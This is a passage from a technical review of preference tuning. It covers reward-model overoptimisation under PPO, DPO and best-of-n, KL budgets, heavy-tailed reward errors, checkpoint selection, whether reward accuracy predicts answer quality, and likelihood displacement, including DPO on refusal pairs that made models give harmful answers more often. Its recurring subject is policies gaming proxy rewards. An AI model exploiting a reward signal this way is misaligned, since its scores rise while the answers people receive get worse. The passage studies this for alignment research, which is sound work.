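Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence from the reference model, but a policy trained without a penalty had about the same gold reward when it reached the same divergence. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early.

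The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold reward. The penalised runs would therefore look like an improvement on a plot of proxy reward against KL. A better frontier is weak evidence of better responses if the plot shows the same reward that training optimised.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. It also applies to only one kind of penalty, and other ways of restraining a policy may work better. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy often exploits a proxy at sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large change in reward. They penalised the size of the training gradient to steer the policy away from these peaks, which gave a higher GPT-judged win rate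 than a KL penalty. Their theory does not rule out broad regions where the proxy is wrong.

Resetting the reference model to a recent copy of the policy during training also improved results on summarisation. After a reset, the training log records KL divergence from the new copy, so an evaluator has to measure divergence from the original model separately.

Stopping training early can work better than a KL penalty when there is a good signal for when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a statistical detector of reward exploitation to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting policy had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than one trained with a KL penalty.

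### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses, each a function of the margin m between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

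| Method | Loss for one pair | Loss at m = 3 | Effect of a larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log(1 / (1 + exp(−m))) | 0.05 | Loss keeps falling |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | (m − 1)² | 4 | Loss rises once m exceeds 1 |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | the larger of 0 and 1 − m | 0 | No change once m exceeds 1 |

GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With a weak penalty, the policies usually did best after training on a quarter of the data, and their win rates declined as the KL divergence kept growing. A developer who trains for one full pass and keeps the last checkpoint may therefore end up with one that performs much worse than the best.

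IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO and ended at lower KL divergences for the same β, as its loss would suggest. SLiC behaved much like DPO. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference model and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so longer summaries were not the only cause.

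The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL grows, but they don't determine the exact form of the curve.

Part of the explanation is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. In an example adapted from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 under the reference model. The data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards. Both the reference model itself and a policy with probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 achieve this. The second policy nearly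 always gives response C, which appears in neither label, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 2.2 nats. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Collecting new comparisons during training does not prevent the problem if the judge is imperfect. In online DPO, the policy generates fresh pairs of responses and a judge labels them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing policies this way, with language models as judges and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. One policy's gold Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, reached 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the conventional Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the version at step 460.

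The judge that trained this policy had learned from the gold labels of a 32-billion-parameter model. An off-the-shelf judge of the same size produced a policy that peaked lower but finished higher, with a rating of 542 at step 460. Which judge looks better therefore depends on whether the policies are compared at their peaks or at the end of training.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

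Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the policy learns from M comparisons and can move at most K nats from the reference model, then

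gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

When K is the smaller term, the limit is the square-root rule from the previous section. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so at most the policy can pick the best of those 2pM. On average, the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

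For example, suppose M = 300,000 and p = 0.01. About 6,000 of the compared responses are relevant to a prompt, and log(6,001) is 8.7. The limit stays at 4.2σ when KL divergence rises above 8.7 nats.

| Comparisons (M) | Data term, p = 0.01 | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7σ |

At the larger sizes, ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats to the useful budget. A tenfold increase in p adds the same amount, but no one can measure p directly. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the data term for 300,000 comparisons would be 6.4 nats. The formula can therefore give a rough range for the KL limit but not an exact setting.

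Aouad and colleagues advise a KL budget near log(pM), or 8.0 nats in the example. They also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can achieve a gain of the same form up to a constant factor, but with a data term of log(p√(2M)), which is only 2.0 nats here. The theory thus gives a ceiling on useful divergence but doesn't guarantee that a policy will benefit from diverging that far. The limit on the gain also flattens instead of falling, so it can't be used to predict how much damage further optimisation would do.

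To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, then used each proxy to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n as high as 8,192. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n.

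The table shows how well four curves fitted these peaks for the smallest proxy. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains.

| Peak gain grows in line with | R², noiseless labels |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly favour a logarithmic curve, but for this proxy they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, R² for √(log M) was still about 0.95 to 0.96.

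These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the recommended budget only indirectly. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from the reference model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so gold reward under PPO may peak at a very different KL divergence.

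### Averaging reward models and the danger of extreme errors

Averaging several reward models can make a larger KL divergence safer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of models n grows, the gold reward of the best policy for the averaged reward approaches that of the best policy for the gold reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models.

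The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If 25 models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 on some response, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. But if all 25 also overrate long responses by 0.3, averaging does not reduce that error. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such errors.

A KL limit can also fail entirely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a very high value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the rewards of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average reward above that level.

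Suppose a response from the reference model has a reward above t with probability 1/t². A policy can raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise match the reference model. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward.

| Rewards above | Reference model's probability | Policy's probability | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 |

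The more extreme the error, the less KL divergence the policy needs to exploit it. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy gets a much higher reward than the reference model with almost no KL divergence, but is no better. If rewards are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.4.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. When they searched for the token sequence that one of the models would score highest, the best reward they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. That sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The problem cannot occur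 if the reward has a fixed maximum, and an evaluator can check for the problem by looking at whether a few responses account for most of the gain in reward.

Light-tailed errors alone do not prevent overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit if true quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured suggest these conditions often fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues think errors are probably not independent of quality.

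### Finding the point at which to stop

No formula gives the right KL limit in advance, so a developer has to find the peak by measurement:

1. **Choose a judge that played no part in training.** Human raters are best if the budget allows. A model judge should not have learned from the same comparisons as the proxy, because it may then share its errors.
2. **Save checkpoints along the KL axis.** Space them roughly evenly in √KL. For DPO, save several in the first quarter of the first pass through the data.
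3. **Sample responses to held-out prompts from every checkpoint.** Measure reverse KL, and have the judge compare the responses with a fixed set from the reference model.
4. **Plot the proxy reward and the judged win rate against KL.** If the proxy reward keeps rising after the win rate has begun to fall, the policy is overoptimising.
5. **Stop at the judged peak.** If several checkpoints are too close to separate, take the one with the lowest KL divergence.
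6. **Test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts,** as with the points on a frontier.

With 500 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured win rate would be about 3.4 points above the true one on average. A single small drop is therefore a poor reason to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) tested a rule that ends training when a separate evaluation declines. The rule stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs too soon, but these were simulations with simple random noise, so the rate could be higher in practice.

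Fitting a curve to a few early checkpoints takes less work, but a small measurement error can move the predicted peak a lot. With gains of 0.8 at 1 nat and 1.2 at 4 nats, the best-of-n formula gives a = 1 and b = 0.2, and predicts a peak at 6.25 nats. If the second gain had been 1.3, the predicted peak would be at about 10 nats. The prediction can help in choosing where to add checkpoints, but the judge still has to score responses on both sides of the peak.

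The search is easier for best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under standard assumptions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. So once it has risen and clearly begun to fall, it will not recover at a larger n. Their method for choosing n requires no training, only a single set of responses with both proxy and true rewards.

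There is no such guarantee for a training run, and the peak may move when the run is repeated. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that models learning to write code began to exploit the reward at substantially different steps across training recipes and across repeated runs. A KL limit from an earlier run is a reasonable starting point, but the developer should measure the peak again whenever the reward model, the data or the training method changes.

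The judge's reliability matters most late in training, when the responses differ most from those the judge was trained on. The gold judge that Raychev and colleagues used agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't establish its accuracy on stories from a heavily optimised policy. A limited follow-up with another model judge was inconclusive. Before relying on a model judge to set the limit, a developer should have people compare some responses from checkpoints before and after the apparent peak.

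## Whether higher reward accuracy means better answers

Reward accuracy measures how a policy scores existing responses, but users read the new responses it writes, so higher accuracy helps them only if those responses also improve. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing accuracy with the quality of generated text, both for policies and for the reward models used to train them.

### The case for accuracy

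DPO training raises reward accuracy almost by design. The loss for a pair falls smoothly as its margin grows, while its contribution to accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 when the margin passes zero. Training needs a smooth loss because a jump gives gradient descent no slope to use. A wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least 0.69, the value at a margin of zero, so the share of wrong pairs cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.1 guarantees that at most 14% of pairs are wrong, but at a loss of 0.5 the bound is 72%, so it is useful only when the loss is low.

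Accuracy is also easy to measure, because an evaluator doesn't need to generate new text or use a judge. The reference model's scores are the same for every checkpoint, so the evaluator needs to compute them only once.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also provides direct evidence. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at several points during training. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Reward accuracy differs from ranking accuracy only in the threshold that the gap between the two log-probabilities has to pass, so the result probably applies to it too.

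### Where accuracy and win rate separate

Later in the same run, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so the usual warning sign of overfitting was missing. Chen, Malladi and colleagues also trained nine versions of the model with different weights on the reference model's log-ratio in the DPO loss. Accuracy and win rate moved together when that weight was large but not when it was small. They suspect that increasing margins too much damages the writing ability a model learned in its first stage of training. They measured distance by how far the model's parameters had moved, so their results don't give a KL divergence at which accuracy stops being informative.

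Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared reward accuracy with win rate, using the summarisation policies from the previous section. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among policies of the same size, accuracy had no discernible relation to win rate, and training loss predicted win rate no better. Accuracy can therefore seem informative in a comparison that mixes small and large models, even though it can't help a developer choose between two checkpoints of the same model.

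### What stored pairs leave out

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a theoretical explanation. They set two conditions for an evaluation based on preference data alone. The evaluation must give a higher score to a response that people are more likely to prefer, and it must count each response in proportion to how often the policy produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Reward accuracy fails the second condition because the dataset determines which responses count.

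Replacing 99% of any policy's responses with gibberish that appears nowhere in the data would make the policy useless without changing its reward accuracy or DPO loss. Every stored response would become 100 times less probable, so both log-ratios in each pair would fall by log 100, or about 4.6, and the margin between them would stay the same. KL divergence would reveal the problem, so it is worth reporting alongside accuracy.

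Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. First, a policy can order the stored pairs better while moving probability to bad responses outside the data. Second, even if the policy generates fresh pairs throughout training, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards predict how strongly people prefer one response over the other, but the win rate is highest when the policy always gives the response that more people prefer.

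Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, that the reference model gives each half the time, and that β is 1. The DPO loss on this pair is lowest, at 0.67, when the policy gives A 60% of the time. A policy that gives A 90% of the time has a loss of 0.98, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.69. Yet it wins 54% of comparisons with the reference model, against 51% for the policy with the lowest loss. The loss favors the policy with the lower win rate partly by design, because it includes a KL penalty. But Zhang and Ranganath construct a case in which the loss falls while neither the win rate nor the KL divergence improves.

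Their theorem covers only what preference data can establish. A win rate still misses errors that the judge doesn't notice.

### Likelihood displacement

The gibberish example is artificial, but DPO can produce a milder version of it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses become less probable on average even though the loss falls. A margin can grow while both responses in a pair become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The probability they lose goes to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

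In a made-up example, a user asks for something harmful, and there are three possible responses. The data contain one pair, in which a polite refusal is preferred to a curt one. The third response, a harmful answer, isn't in the data. The table uses a β of 1.

| | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Harmful answer | Margin | DPO loss | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
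| Displacement, early | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Displacement, late | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| No displacement | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

All three trained policies have 100% reward accuracy and ranking accuracy. The last two also have the same margin and loss, but one gives the harmful answer 73% of the time and the other 10%. They differ in the log-probability of the preferred response, which fell by 0.69 in one and rose by 0.51 in the other. Their KL divergence also differs, but it would not be clear from a figure of 1.22 nats alone whether the policy had moved towards good answers or bad ones.

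Whether training takes the harmful route depends on how the model represents words. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Each token also has a list, and the better it matches the hidden embedding, the more probable the token. To favour one token over another, training moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the two tokens' lists. If the tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder can point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

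A simplified version gives each token a single number, fixed during training, for how strongly it expresses disagreement: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". Because the number for "No" is 1 lower than the number for "Never", training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding towards less disagreement. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, the log-probabilities then change in the proportions −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". When the ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" has grown by a factor of 1.5, the ratio of "Yes" to "No" has grown by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

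Razin, Malladi and colleagues observed this in real models. In each run, they trained a model on a single question about whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the displacement was benign. These figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts.

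### How training on refusals reduced refusals

The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and if both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

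| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on test prompts were similar. The drops happened because, for more than 70% of prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training therefore mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, and the probability that refusals lost went to harmful answers. A conflict between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops, because the training aimed only at refusal.

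To find the pairs responsible, the researchers defined a similarity score. Let h⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred response, and h⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − h⁺ · h⁺

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity, and a higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. In tests on UltraFeedback, the groups of pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the log-probability of preferred responses. The number of characters that differ between the two responses did not predict the falls.

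For the refusal data, Razin, Malladi and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, whose responses were clearly different. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate, making them more useful than the full dataset. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

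A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses is not always a bad sign. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on those same responses before DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that the preferred responses then resemble the reference model's own output, so their average log-ratio is roughly the negative of the forward KL divergence and has to fall below zero as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their summarisation experiments, the win rate first improved as this average fell and declined only after it had fallen further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues also think such falls are often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models. A moderate fall is therefore a reason to check whether the policy's responses have become worse.

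### Accurate reward models and the policies they train

Developers who use RLHF usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a standard set of response pairs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) provided the strongest early evidence for this practice. Frick, Li and colleagues used each of nine reward models to rank 16 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired the top response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

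Frick and colleagues compared many predictors of those votes for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. The best was reward-model accuracy on 16,038 human preference pairs, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose slightly, to about 0.80, when they used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompts, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness. Accuracy on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. So how well accuracy predicted the votes depended on which pairs were used to measure it.

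The figure of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the best result among many predictors is probably partly due to luck. The test pairs also came from the same website as the final votes, so they matched the outcome unusually well.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness that ranged in accuracy from 44% to 77%. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies, and the authors suggest that the most accurate ones led to overfitting. But the policies were scored by three other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best ones used in training. The experiment also covered only one dataset and one reward-model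 architecture, so it is weak evidence that high accuracy does harm.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more convincing reason why accuracy is not enough. A reward model also has to give clearly different rewards to the responses that the policy is likely to write. The paper measures this by reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's expected reward.

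Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and almost never writes gibberish. Suppose also that people rank the four, from best to worst, as C, B, A and gibberish. Both reward models below rank them in the same order, so both have perfect accuracy on these responses.

| | Gibberish | A | B | C | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
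| Reward model 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00004 |

The second model provides almost no training signal to move the policy from A to C. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. The variances here differ by a factor of 1,600, so the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the second model.

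The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO, and used a strong reward model as the gold standard. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of stored response pairs and pairs written by the starting policy. A sixth ranked responses the same way as the gold standard but with much smaller differences between their rewards.

| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored pairs | Reward variance |
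|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect rankings, small differences | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The sixth model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, partly explains the negative correlation, and Razin, Wang and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. In the first five rows, the proxy with the highest accuracy on stored pairs had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. Proxies of this kind were poor for training and tended to cause overoptimisation.

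In the same experiments, more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. High variance wasn't enough without accuracy either. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward but not in gold reward. In best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice because the method uses only the order of the scores.

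### Newer evidence and replies in defence of accuracy

The point about best-of-n helps reconcile the conflicting results. Frick and colleagues similarly used their reward models to rank responses from the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the size of each reward matters too, and the reward model has to score responses that change as the policy changes.

Later work mostly fits this pattern. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that more accurate reward models gave better best-of-n results on code and mathematics. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark built from mostly unpublished human prompts and evaluated more than 100 reward models. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n performance and was a helpful but less reliable guide for PPO. A high-scoring reward model could produce a much worse policy if the reward model and policy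 came from different model families. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a reward model by rank alone.

Two studies of reinforcement learning found weaker relations. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best results on a chat benchmark, but higher RewardBench accuracy did not necessarily lead to better results. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose a response. Their accuracy correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the quality of the trained policies. On one benchmark, nearly all of them scored between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with policy quality. A score based on both their choices and a check of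 their reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on that benchmark.

In the broadest test so far, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with RLOO, each with 13 different reward models. The correlation between reward-model accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Relation between its accuracy and the result |
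|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Choosing pairs for DPO | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-n | Strong |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | Helpful but limited |
| Razin, Wang and colleagues | RLOO | −0.51 on stored pairs |
| *R-Align* | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Shang and colleagues explain the weak relation by showing that some reward errors do no harm and a few help. In a simple form of their theory, the policy's score for a response grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.10, and all others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.8, so the mediocre response's score grows at a rate of 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 and the best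 one's at 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its score falls slowly instead, and the policy moves directly to the best response.

They used this to design a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response scores below the policy's average reward, because such a response is unlikely to gain probability. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still below 0.4. It has to be computed separately for each policy, which is consistent with the finding of Razin, Wang and colleagues that different policies learn best from different reward models.

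The other way to make accuracy more useful is to choose better test pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that accuracy on its pairs predicts best-of-n and PPO results much better than accuracy on other benchmarks does. Frick and colleagues found a similar contrast between their own pairs and RewardBench. Accuracy is most informative on pairs that resemble the prompts and responses the reward model will score. Even then, the evidence from reinforcement learning supports using accuracy to reject poor reward models, but not to pick the best of several good ones.

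### What to check when accuracy rises

For a policy trained with DPO, four further measurements help to show whether a rise in reward accuracy reflects better answers.

A first check for displacement is to compare the average log-probability of the preferred responses on held-out pairs with its value under the reference model. If the average is stable or rising, displacement is unlikely to be a general problem, though the average can hide it on one kind of prompt. If the average is falling, sampling new responses to the same prompts can show what has replaced the preferred ones. Prompts whose two stored responses are nearly alike, such as two refusals, are the most important to check.

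The next step is to check why the average margin grew. If it grew only because rejected responses became less probable, the policy has learned what to avoid, but the data do not determine what it will write instead.

Length is a common shortcut. If the preferred response is the longer one in 65% of pairs, a policy that always favours length has a reward accuracy of 65%. An evaluator can detect this by computing accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A policy that orders 90% of the first group correctly but only 30% of the second still has an overall accuracy of 69%. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested how well length alone predicted the implicit rewards of newly generated responses. Length predicted them best for small models and for policies trained with a tight KL budget, so a low KL divergence does not rule out this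 shortcut.

The most important check is the win rate on fresh responses, measured as in the previous section. Zhang and Ranganath also recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. If reward accuracy keeps rising after the win rate stops rising, the extra accuracy is not improving the answers. If both are rising, the win rate among responses of similar length shows whether the judge is rewarding anything besides length.

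## Whether KL divergence predicts loss of general capability

A win rate measures whether a policy's answers have improved on the tested prompts, but not whether the policy has become worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic or translation. Many researchers take a low KL divergence as evidence that it hasn't. This inference has mathematical support only for the prompts on which they measured the divergence. For other prompts it has to be tested experimentally, and experimental results conflict.

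### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose that every response gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the prompts used to measure the KL divergence, the policy's average score can differ from the reference model's by at most

√(KL / 2)

where KL is the total for a whole response. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a version of this limit in two steps. The average score can't change by more than the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move between responses to turn one model's distribution into the other's. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance to √(KL/2). It holds for both reverse and forward KL.

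| KL divergence per response (nats) | Largest possible change in average score |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 point |
| 0.02 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 50 points |
| 2 | 100 points |

The limit is not overly cautious, because a policy can answer 40% of questions correctly where the reference model answers 50%, with a KL divergence between them as low as 0.02 nats.

Most preference-tuned policies are much further from their reference models than that. The GPT-2 policy that Amini and colleagues measured was at 6.8 nats, which is too far for the limit to rule out any loss of capability. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points on 100-token responses, the divergence could be no more than 0.0002 nats per token.

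The limit also assumes that the evaluator samples responses from the same distributions that the KL divergence compares. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, and training swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but under greedy decoding the model goes from always answering that question correctly to always answering it incorrectly.

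### How an average hides a damaged ability

Suppose that 1% of an evaluator's prompts ask for translations, and that the policy has a KL divergence of 10 nats on those prompts and 0.1 nats on the rest. The average is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.2 nats.

A policy with a KL divergence of 0.2 nats on every prompt has the same average. Its translation score can fall by at most 32 points, whereas the first policy may have lost all ability to translate. An average benchmark score would barely reflect that loss either, because a complete failure at translation lowers the average over all prompts by at most 1 point.

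A small sample may miss the problem. If the evaluator draws 100 prompts at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a translation request, in which case the measured KL divergence is 0.1 nats. A larger sample makes the average more precise, but the evaluator would need separate figures for each kind of prompt to see the damage.

If the prompts used to measure KL divergence include no translation, the result places no limit on how much worse the policy has become at translating. In principle, a policy could match the reference model exactly on chat prompts and produce nonsense on all others. Real networks use the same parameters for many tasks, so a large change on one task may well come with changes on others. This is a reason to expect some relation between KL divergence on one set of prompts and lost ability on another, but the strength of that relation has to be measured.

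### The evidence from RL's Razor

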